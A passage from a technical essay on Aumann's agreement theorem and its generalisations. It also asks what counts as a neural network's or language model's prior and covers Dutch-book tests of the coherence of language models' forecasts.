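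2. Let K be the set of states at which the two posteriors are common certainty. By step 1 and certainty reflection, whenever K contains a state, it contains each agent's information at that state. K is therefore a conditioning event for both agents, so the smallest shared event at the true state, H, lies inside K.
3. H is a union of pieces that represent Alice's information at various states, and Alice gives E probability q_A on each piece. Averaging over the pieces gives E probability q_A under Alice's distribution for H. The same argument gives q_B for Bob.
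4. By local consistency, Alice and Bob have the same distribution for H, so q_A = q_B.

The averaging in step 3 can fail when Alice's pieces overlap. With three equally likely states, for example, the event {2} has probability 1/2 given {1, 2} and given {2, 3}, but 1/3 given their union. Yang and Brandenburger avoid this problem because intersections are also conditioning events. The overlap {2} would then be a piece too, and the event {2} has probability 1 given that piece, so the event would not have the same probability given every piece. When it does, adding the probabilities for two pieces and subtracting the probability for their overlap gives q_A for the union.

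### Why local consistency is not enough

Yang and Brandenburger show with four states, a, b, c and d, why 1-closedness matters. Alice's conditioning events are {a, d}, {b, c} and Ω, and Bob's are {a, b, c}, {d} and Ω. Given Ω, both are certain of d. Their other opinions are as follows:

| True state | Alice's information | Alice is certain of | Bob's information | Bob is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
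| a | {a, d} | d | {a, b, c} | c |
| b | {b, c} | b | {a, b, c} | c |
| c | {b, c} | b | {a, b, c} | c |
| d | {a, d} | d | {d} | d |

Suppose the true state is b. Alice is certain that the state is b, and Bob is certain that it is c. In both b and c, Alice gives the event {b} probability 1, Bob gives it probability 0, and both are certain that the state is b or c. Their disagreement about {b} is therefore common certainty.

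Alice and Bob nevertheless satisfy the chain rule and certainty reflection. They share only one conditioning event, Ω, and have the same distribution given Ω, so they also satisfy local consistency. They have a common prior and information partitions. But the prior gives b and c probability zero, so it does not constrain their beliefs after they learn that the state is not d. Aumann's theorem excludes such cases by requiring positive probabilities.

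The example violates 1-closedness because Alice is certain of b given {b, c}, but {b} isn't one of her conditioning events. Yang and Brandenburger repair this by expanding each agent's conditioning events to include every event to which the agent gives probability 1, along with the necessary unions and intersections. They prove that repeating this step always produces a 1-closed family after finitely many rounds.

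In the example, one round is enough to remove the open disagreement. Both agents can now recognise b when it is true, so both give {b} probability 1 there. Bob was originally certain of c at b, so the repair has changed his opinion as well as his information. It has also made {b, c} a conditioning event for both agents, and given that event, Alice is still certain of b and Bob of c. Yang and Brandenburger conclude that agreement on shared events has to be checked after the repair, because a conflict may not be visible from the original conditioning events.

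Local consistency can also hold when the agents' overall distributions give positive probability to entirely different states. In another of their examples, given Ω, Alice assigns probability 1/2 to each of a and b, while Bob assigns 1/2 to each of c and d. But {a, b} is a conditioning event for both, and given {a, b} both consider a and b equally likely. If the true state is a, it is common certainty that each gives {a} probability 1/2. Bob's overall distribution gives {a, b} probability zero, so his probabilities given {a, b} cannot come from conditioning that distribution.

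The conditioning events that the agents share determine how much weaker local consistency is than a common prior. Agents who share only Ω must have the same overall distribution, while those who share a small event around the true state can differ about everything outside it. One could look for such differences between two language models by giving both the same prompt, but the theorem also requires the chain rule and common certainty.

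Yang and Brandenburger show that with common knowledge instead of common certainty, local consistency is sufficient for the theorem, without certainty reflection or 1-closedness, because knowledge directly limits which states are possible. They leave open whether the version with common certainty needs certainty reflection.

### Plausibility measures and sets of priors

A plausibility measure gives each event a value from an ordered scale. The values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable with each other. In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) ask which properties of probability a belief model must retain for Neeman's bound on disagreement to hold.

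One required property is an operation that combines the plausibilities of disjoint events as addition combines their probabilities. Another is that if an event's plausibility lies between two values given each of several disjoint events, it must also lie between them given their union. When the two values are the same, this second property is union consistency, so agents who share such a measure and have common knowledge of their posteriors must agree exactly.

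Pacuit and Yang need further assumptions to bound disagreement when knowledge is only nearly common. One of their theorems assumes a form of multiplication that satisfies the chain rule. Another does not use multiplication but requires certain plausibilities to be comparable. Their results cover conditional probability spaces and lexicographic probabilities, which are ranked lists of priors in which a lower-ranked prior matters only when those above it do not settle the question. They report that the bound usually fails or becomes trivial for belief models without the required properties.

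Agents who cannot settle on one prior may have a set of priors and condition each prior on what they learn. Pacuit and Yang represent a pair of priors as a plausibility measure whose values are pairs of numbers. If two agents share the pair of priors, and the posteriors each prior gives them are common knowledge, they must agree on both posteriors, because Aumann's theorem applies to each prior separately.

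Agreement can fail if the agents report only the range of their posteriors. Suppose two coins are tossed independently. One is fair, and the other lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Each value in that range gives one prior. Agent 1 learns only whether the coins match, and agent 2 learns nothing. Both agents assess the probability that the fair coin landed heads.

Every prior gives agent 2 a posterior of 1/2. A prior on which the second coin has probability θ of landing heads gives agent 1 a posterior of θ if the coins match and 1 − θ if they do not. Agent 1's range is therefore 0.1 to 0.9 in both cases, so both this range and agent 2's probability of exactly 1/2 are common knowledge. As with confidence, the range does not show which way agent 1's evidence points.

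Statisticians call this widening dilation, and Jiji Zhang, Hailin Liu and Teddy Seidenfeld examined its connection with open disagreement in 2018. To see the connection, suppose the lowest of agent 1's posteriors for an event is 0.1 in every cell inside P. Every prior must then give the event a probability of at least 0.1 given P, because that probability is an average over those cells. The same holds for agent 2's lowest posterior. If the two agents' lowest posteriors differ, the smaller one must be below the lowest probability given P. That agent's information has then lowered the bottom of the range, whatever the agent learned. If no information has this effect, agents with a shared set of priors cannot openly disagree about the lowest probability.

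### Beliefs that do not add up

Some theories of choice under uncertainty use non-additive beliefs, in which the degrees of belief in two disjoint events need not sum to the degree of belief in their union. *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree* (Zimper, 2007) shows that agreement can fail for agents who start with the same non-additive beliefs and update them in the same way.

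Zimper's agents mix an ordinary probability with a fixed amount of optimism. Suppose their degree of belief in any event other than the impossible and the certain one is

v(A) = 0.1 + 0.8 π(A),

where π is a probability distribution. An optimistic agent who learns B then believes A to degree v(A and B)/v(B). Let π give each of states 1 to 4 probability 1/8 and give state 5 probability 1/2. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}, and A is the event {2, 3}.

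If the true state is 1, agent 1 has learned {1, 2}. Its degree of belief in A is v({2})/v({1, 2}) = 0.2/0.3 = 2/3, and it would be the same if agent 1 had learned {3, 4}. Agent 2's degree of belief is v({2, 3})/v({1, 2, 3, 4}) = 0.3/0.5 = 3/5. These degrees of belief are common knowledge, but they differ. With ordinary probabilities, both would be 1/2. Union consistency fails because the fixed 0.1 raises the degree of belief more when the agent has learned a less probable event.

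Agents who update differently can disagree even with the same information. After learning {1, 2}, Zimper's pessimistic agent would believe A to degree 1/3 and the optimistic agent to degree 2/3. More evidence can widen the disagreement. As the evidence becomes more specific, its prior probability falls towards zero, and the optimist's degree of belief approaches 1 while the pessimist's approaches 0. Zimper presents these updating rules as models of psychological bias rather than as rational ways to learn.

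### Probabilities for observations only

Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026), in *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, keep ordinary probabilities but don't assume a true state of the world. One reason to drop this assumption is that a quantum measurement may not reveal a fact that existed beforehand. Their theorem needs only a joint distribution over three measurement outcomes, one that Alice observes, one that Bob observes, and one that both want to predict. If Alice and Bob share this distribution, condition it on their own outcomes, and have common knowledge of their posteriors, then their posteriors are equal.

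The proof considers the outcomes compatible with common knowledge of the posteriors. With probability 1, Alice observes one of her compatible outcomes exactly when Bob observes one of his, so both posteriors equal the probability of the predicted outcome given effectively the same event. The proof holds even if one measurement disturbs another or the measurements have no definite order.

Cepollaro and Di Biagio note that the triples of outcomes can serve as Aumann's states, so the shared distribution is still a common prior, but it covers only what the agents observe and what they want to predict. The theorem does not apply where no such distribution exists. Earlier work had found hypothetical physical systems in which Alice is certain of an event and Bob is certain that it is false, but the event concerned the outcome of a measurement that nobody performed. Cepollaro and Di Biagio think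 their theorem might also fail when one observer performs a quantum measurement on another, as in the Wigner's friend thought experiment.

### What the agents must share

None of these theorems allows the agents' opinions to be wholly unrelated. Each requires common knowledge or common certainty of the opinions or decisions in question, together with the following:

| Approach | What the agents must share | What else the theorem requires |
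|---|---|---|
| Aumann's theorem | A prior over states, or at least the event's probability given P | Conditioning, with positive probability for the cells |
| Decision rules | A rule, or at least its decision given P | Union consistency |
| Following the better informed | No explicit rule, but equally informed agents must decide alike | Samet's principle and expandability |
| Conditional probability spaces, with common knowledge | Probabilities given the smallest shared conditioning event | Concentration and the chain rule |
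| Conditional probability spaces, with common certainty | Probabilities given the smallest shared conditioning event | Concentration, the chain rule, certainty reflection and 1-closedness |
| Plausibility measures | A plausibility measure | Union consistency |
| Sets of priors | The set of priors | Common knowledge of the posterior from each prior, not just the range |
| Measurement outcomes | A joint distribution over both observations and the outcome to be predicted | Conditioning |

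## What could count as a trained network's prior

Researchers have used the word "prior" for at least four things in neural networks, though nobody writes a prior into one. These are distributions over different things, and conditioning means something different for each.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a list of probabilities. The weights start out random. Training changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error on a set of examples. This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent if each step uses a small random batch of the examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

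A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

### A distribution over functions

Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function from inputs to outputs. Random weights therefore give each function f a probability P(f), the chance that a network with fresh random weights computes f. Conditioning on a set of training examples S would mean drawing random weights many times and keeping only the networks that get every example right. For a function that fits the examples,

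P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit.

This would take too long for any large network, so engineers use gradient descent instead. P(f) then works as a prior only if gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as P(f | S) predicts. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives idealised conditions under which gradient descent would sample from a Bayesian posterior. The noise from the random batches must be equally strong in every direction, constant throughout training, and of the right overall size. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports a close match in experiments on small logical functions, with some possible exceptions.

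The best-known evidence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a small network a million times, from different random weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used 10,000 training images, and the researchers identified the function it learned by its labels for 100 further images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those images, but the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both gradient descent and an approximation of the posterior P(f | S). The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the approximate posterior. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network's tendency to learn functions that work well on new images comes mainly from P(f), and that the training method makes only second-order differences.

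Their approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein tested finite networks by drawing random weights until a network fitted all the training examples. Networks found this way did worse on new data than trained ones, but the method is so slow that they could use at most 32 examples. A later study with much more data found that typical networks that fit the examples do about as well as trained ones, or better.

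Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, attribute the conflict to the amount of data. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how accurate a typical random network is if it fits all the training examples. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the accuracies on new images were:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
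|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank with more data in most comparisons, though for a deeper network it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The evidence therefore supports the Bayesian reading better when data is plentiful. But equal accuracy does not show that the two methods favour the same functions, and these networks were very different from a modern language model, with at most about 150,000 weights, each either 1 or −1.

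*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) raises the possibility that the randomness and finite steps of practical training erase some of the influence of the initial weights. This alone would not count against the Bayesian reading, because a draw from a posterior does not depend on the weights at which the search started.

Even if the match were perfect, P(f) would be the prior of the training procedure, not of the trained network. Suppose functions that label a certain image "odd" have 70% of the posterior probability. A Bayesian would give "odd" probability 0.7, but a single training run yields one function, which labels the image either odd or even. Recovering the 0.7 would require training many networks and counting their answers. For a language model, f is a complete rule for turning prompts into next-token probabilities, so P(f) is a distribution over possible language models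 and does not directly assign a probability to an event such as rain.

There is also no special reason to treat P(f) as the right prior. Later work by Mingard and others attributes the success of neural networks partly to a preference for simple functions in P(f). *Solomonoff induction* (2026) replies that every predictor favours functions that are simple by some standard, and that this prior is "strictly unjustified". P(f) may suit the data people usually give to networks, but that is an assumption about the data.

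### A distribution over text

A language model also defines a distribution over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) P(t₂ | t₁) … P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

If each complete text is a state, a prompt is the event that the text begins with certain tokens. Conditioning on the prompt means removing every text that begins differently and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, as in Aumann's model. The network therefore satisfies the chain rule by construction, and this prior exists.

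The weights alone do not settle it, however. The network computes a score x for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

p(token k) = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T),

where the sum covers all tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) suggests using whatever temperature the developers used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

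The bigger problem is that the states are texts, not ways the world might be. A text may say that it is raining because it is raining, because the writer is mistaken, or because it is a novel. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) describes how beliefs about the world would enter the distribution of an ideal model:

p(text) = Σ p(w) p(text | w),

where w is what a writer believes the world to be like. This formula does contain a prior over worlds, p(w), but it is mixed up with writers' habits. If 30% of texts mention rain, perhaps 30% of writers believe it is raining and all of them mention it, or perhaps 60% believe it and half of them mention it.

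A proposition can also be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues showed in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that this distorts multiple-choice answers. "Computer" and "PC" may express the same answer, but they compete for probability, so a correct answer can lose to a wrong one with fewer synonyms. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) proves that a coherent distribution must give logically equivalent sentences the same probability. The chain rule for tokens does not require this. "It is wet and windy" and "It is windy and wet" are different strings, so their probabilities as text can differ without inconsistency.

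A language model can assign coherent probabilities to text even when its answers imply incoherent probabilities about the world. Suppose a model gives "yes" probability 0.8 after "Is it raining?" and also after "Is it dry?". Read as probabilities of rain and no rain, these are incoherent because they sum to 1.6. They are still coherent as probabilities of text, because no text begins with both questions and the chain rule does not connect what follows one with what follows the other.

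### From "yes" to a probability

Getting a prior over facts from the distribution over text requires a rule that converts token probabilities into probabilities for propositions. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* considers three such rules. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns probability 0.60 to "yes", 0.10 to other affirmative answers, 0.15 to "no", 0.12 to "probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant answers.

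- Counting only "yes" gives 0.60, but ignores other ways of agreeing.
- Counting all affirmative answers gives 0.70, but treats irrelevant answers as if they were denials.
- Dividing the affirmative answers by the affirmative and negative answers together gives 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, but ignores "probably".

The paper rejects all three. The word "probably" expresses a degree of confidence, but the model also assigns a probability to the word itself, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, and there is no reason to treat one wording as a better measure of the model's beliefs than another.

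*Are language models rational?* (2024) defends the last of these rules as a definition of a model's degree of belief. The definition excludes hedged answers so that one can check whether a model's hedges match its degree of belief. It does not require the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to one. On this view, a model whose probabilities do not sum to one still has degrees of belief, but they are irrational.

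The paper adds that a model trained only to predict text has no reason to be coherent, since the text it learns from contradicts itself. Training a model to be truthful changes this, because incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate. For example, the model that gave both rain and no rain probability 0.8 has a total squared error of 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 whether or not it rains, while giving both 0.5 would guarantee an error of 0.50. The argument concerns how a model trained to be truthful ought to answer, and leaves open whether its answers are coherent in practice. The paper does not extend the argument to Bayesian updating, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model.

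A language model's prior over text can lead it to a wrong answer even when a question has only one possible answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked a small version of Llama 3 to count repeated letters. It did well when the answer was a multiple of ten, but for most other numbers it was wrong every time. In another task, it correctly decoded the letters of "infidel" one by one and then wrote "infield". Round numbers and common words are good guesses about text, but the prompts already determined the answers. Adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" considerably improved performance on some tasks, so how much this prior influences an answer also depends on the prompt.

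### A prior elicited by prompting

An experimenter can elicit a prior from a model instead of deriving one from token probabilities. An elicited prior is a distribution inferred from the model's answers to prompts, and it can be over anything the experimenter asks about, such as how long men live.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and gave it to GPT-4 in a fresh prompt. After enough rounds, the predictions should follow the model's prior for lifespans, if each prediction is a random draw from its posterior.

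This happens because one round leaves the prior unchanged. If lifespans follow the prior, and someone picks each man's age at random from his lifespan, then lifespans and ages together follow the model's joint distribution. Replacing each lifespan with a new one drawn from the posterior for that age preserves the joint distribution, so the new lifespans also follow the prior. Under mild conditions, a chain that starts from any other distribution of lifespans moves towards the prior.

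Suppose a model's prior allows only lifespans of 50 and 100, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If a man is over 50, his lifespan must be 100. An age of 50 or less is twice as likely for a man who will live to 50 as for one who will live to 100, so the posterior probability of a lifespan of 50, given such an age, is 1/3. If the current prediction is 50 with probability x, the next one is 50 with probability (1 + x)/6.

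| Round | Chance of predicting 50 if the chain starts at 50 | Chance of predicting 50 if the chain starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

Both chains settle on the prior probability of 0.2. If the model always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its posterior, every prediction after the start would be 100, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model's prior gave a lifespan of 50 zero probability. If the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.5, the chain would settle on 0.11. A chain can thus settle on a stable distribution that is not the model's prior, and it can do so even when the model has no prior.

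Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question, at temperature 1. GPT-4's most common answers about everyday quantities, such as film lengths and baking times, matched those from experiments on people. Most of its elicited prior for a coin's proportion of heads lay close to 0 or 1, as it does for people. The method also gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

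Zhu and Griffiths also used GPT-4's elicited prior about how strongly a protein affects a gene to predict its judgments about new data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, against 0.85 for predictions from a uniform prior. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior gave a slightly smaller average error. The elicited prior therefore has some predictive value, but these results do not show that GPT-4 conditioned this prior on the new data. Zhu and Griffiths say the key assumption of their method is that models answer with draws from a posterior.

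### A prior implied by predictions

The prior a language model uses may differ from the one stated in its output. A language model can adjust its output to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If this adjustment is Bayesian, the model's predictions without any examples should reveal its prior.

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) compares this prior with one elicited from the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks included predicting heart disease and the progress of diabetes from patients' measurements. In a linear model, each measurement has a coefficient that determines how much it raises or lowers the prediction. To elicit a prior, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 wordings of the task. To find the in-context prior, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to act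 as a linear model and predict outcomes for made-up patients. They then calculated which coefficients best reproduced the predictions, and repeated this many times.

Both procedures yield a distribution over the same coefficients, so a model that consistently used one prior should give roughly the same distribution both ways. Capstick and colleagues measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, and found values from 0.15 for an underactive thyroid to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The in-context priors were often centred near zero, as would be expected if the model had little information about which measurements mattered. They suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo contained relevant knowledge that its predictions did not reflect.

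One could still treat both distributions as posteriors from a single larger prior, conditioned on different prompts, but then the wording of a request would have to count as evidence about what causes heart disease. Treating genes as information, as Aumann allowed, raises the same difficulty.

The researchers then added real examples to the prompt and checked whether the model's predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires given its in-context prior. The predictions did so on the diabetes dataset but not on the heart disease dataset. On the other three datasets, GPT-3.5-turbo did not reliably make linear predictions, which makes the estimates of its updated coefficients less trustworthy.

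Coins provide a simpler test, because the correct posterior is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several small open models 50 versions of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Models not trained to follow instructions mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when told how often the coin landed heads. Showing models a series of flips worked much better. Three flips reduced the error, but a hundred did not remove it completely.

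Gupta and colleagues also gave the models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed halfway from 75% to 25%. The models' probabilities broadly matched a Bayesian calculation that gives older flips less weight. If each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, for example, a flip from 20 tosses ago has 12% of its original weight.

Whether it is a mistake to discount older coin flips depends on the prior. Someone who is certain that the coin's bias never changes should give all the flips equal weight, so discounting is a mistake. If they think the bias may drift, conditioning leads them to give recent flips more weight, which is close to discounting. The same answers can therefore come from faulty updating of one prior or nearly correct updating of another. Gupta and colleagues say only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly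 Bayesian.

All of these findings come from older models, and newer ones may behave differently. Capstick and colleagues expected later models to imitate a linear model more consistently, which would make their comparison more reliable. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues have since found that language models fail to apply Bayes' rule correctly, but do much better after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model. How a model updates therefore depends on its training, and may change between versions.

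### Probabilities inferred from choices

Some systems output only an action or a label, not a probability. Savage's theory of rational choice offers a way to attribute probabilistic beliefs to such systems, because it derives probabilities from preferences between acts. Savage defines an act as a rule that gives an outcome for every state.

Suppose an agent can choose between $100 if it rains and $100 if a fair draw from 100 numbered tickets produces a number from 1 to 60. If it is indifferent between them, its probability for rain is 0.6. Savage's axioms ensure that all such comparisons are consistent with one another. They include the sure-thing principle and transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution, together with a utility function, for which it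 always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

On this approach, a probability need not correspond to anything inside the agent. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* distinguishes this behaviourist view from the mentalist view that degrees of belief are real internal states that help cause behaviour. The paper argues that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean the mentalist kind. Aumann's theorem needs only the probabilities, so the behaviourist view would be enough for it.

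If the axioms fail, there may be no such distribution. Suppose one urn has equal numbers of red and black balls and another has an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Preferring it for red implies that red has a probability below 1/2 in the second urn, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, yet the two probabilities must sum to one. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that weaker axioms allow such preferences. The agent then has a set of priors and judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Even this rule cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x.

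Savage's theorem assumes knowledge of the agent's preference between every pair of acts, which no experiment can establish. Andrews therefore proposes testing AI systems with related theorems that apply to a finite number of answers. One, by Bruno de Finetti, states that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. A computer can calculate the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked, which is zero only for coherent answers. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, the loss is 5 cents.

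Another test, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, needs only an agent's choices. The agent divides a budget between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry, at various prices. The test assumes that the agent never values an extra dollar more as it gets richer. If the agent buys more rain tickets than dry tickets when rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40 cents, its probability for rain must be at least 0.6. If it also buys more dry tickets than rain tickets when the prices are reversed, that probability must be at most 0.4, so no prior fits both choices.

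If the agent had bought more of whichever ticket was cheaper, the two choices would have shown only that its probability for rain was between 0.4 and 0.6. A finite number of choices can show that no prior fits, but they usually can't identify a unique prior. If the choices pass the test, at least one combination of prior and utility function fits them, and no further test of the same choices could show otherwise. Andrews stresses that both the prior and the utility function may still be terrible.

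As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied this test to a language model's choices. He mentions that Yamin and colleagues found that year that the probabilities language models state do not fully explain their decisions. A prior inferred from a model's choices might therefore differ from one obtained by asking the model.

A system that only attaches labels reveals less about its probabilities. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, labelling a scan "tumour" makes sense when the probability of a tumour is at least 0.1. The label therefore shows that the system's probability is at least 0.1 only if the system weighs the two errors that way. An ordinary image classifier gives the same label however bad each error is, so one cannot find its probability more precisely by varying the stakes.

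### Too many candidates

Several distributions could be called a trained network's prior, but none is known to do everything that Aumann's theorem requires. Conditioning a language model's distribution over text gives its output exactly, but that distribution is over strings, not facts. Elicited and in-context priors are about facts, but they can differ within one model, and the model's answers follow from them only some of the time.

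Inspecting a network's internals may not reveal its prior, because finding a coherent distribution in the weights would not show that it represents what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that an internal representation must be coherent to count as belief, but that too many other things are also coherent. For example, a network might represent which sentences most Westerners believe, or which are both true and easy to verify.

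It is unclear how many agents a model contains. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, before testing its coherence, because there may be no reason for its answers in different roles to agree. If so, a single network might have a separate prior for each role.

Anyone who applies Aumann's theorem to a network has to specify which distribution is the prior and show that the network's answers follow from it. Two language models with the same architecture may have the same distribution over functions before training, and two trained on much the same text may have similar distributions over strings. Neither condition implies that the models have the same prior over facts.

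## Whether language models' probabilities fit a single distribution

Aumann's theorem applies to a model's answers only if they all fit a single probability distribution. Otherwise, the model has no prior in Aumann's sense for those questions, so there is none for another agent to share. Researchers can check whether the answers fit one distribution without knowing how the network works or how its forecasts turn out.

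A language model's probabilities fit a single distribution only if they are coherent with one another at any one time and, when the model receives new information, its new probabilities follow from the old ones by conditioning. A model can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a model might rate rain as more likely if the air pressure falls, and give rain 60% and dry weather 40%. If it is then told that the pressure has fallen and gives rain 30% and dry weather 70%, each pair of answers sums to 100%, but no single distribution yields all of these probability judgments.

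### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's theorem, that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them, to measure how incoherent language models' forecasts are. They treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and let an imaginary bettor buy or sell tickets at those prices. A computer lists every outcome that the events can distinguish, then searches for the bets with the best worst case:

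largest sure profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative for a sale. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The tickets bought and sold may total at most 1, because otherwise the bettor could multiply any sure profit without limit. The search is a linear program, like the test for a common prior.

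In one example, a model forecast a stock's next daily return in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. Suppose a bettor can trade tickets at these probabilities, each paying $1 if the return falls in its range. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 26.1 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents, or 0.011 per unit staked.

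This profit also equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single answer. In the example, raising the two lower answers by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

Suppose some distribution comes within one percentage point of every answer. Under that distribution, each ticket's price is wrong by at most a cent, so a bettor who stakes one unit expects to gain at most a cent. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected profit, so no Dutch book can guarantee more than a cent. The converse follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

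Having a prior can therefore be a matter of degree. If the largest sure profit is 0.002, some distribution matches every answer to within 0.2 percentage points, but if it is 0.2, every distribution misses at least one answer by 20 points or more. A profit of zero shows that some distribution fits the answers, but not that it produced them. Asking about more events can raise the profit but never lower it. Coherent forecasts can also be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

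### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025, and showed models the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the researchers asked about each event in a fresh session. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, using many variations of the questions.

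The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent, was not the newest or most capable of the 15 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

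Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. In one comparison, the researchers asked about two stocks together, then added events that concerned both, such as both returns falling below −1. Adding these events raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by 0.0024. Part of the increase could have come from asking more questions, so they also compared sets of eight events each. Sets were more incoherent when their joint events added up to one of the single-stock events.

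Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning" or "My phone battery is at 70%". Most of the notes increased incoherence, in some cases by a factor of ten. A Bayesian might treat some notes as weak evidence, such as a requester's optimism about a stock, but the updated probabilities would still be coherent because every question in a set came with the same note.

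In the earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models separately on ten rules of probability, such as the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). They also found that more consistent models were more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some of the rules. They then tried to repair a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers until no bettor could profit from them. The repaired forecasts satisfied the rules used in the repair, but were no better on other rules and no more accurate. If the original answers had been independent noisy readings of one good distribution, combining them should have brought the forecasts closer to it.

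### One conversation or many

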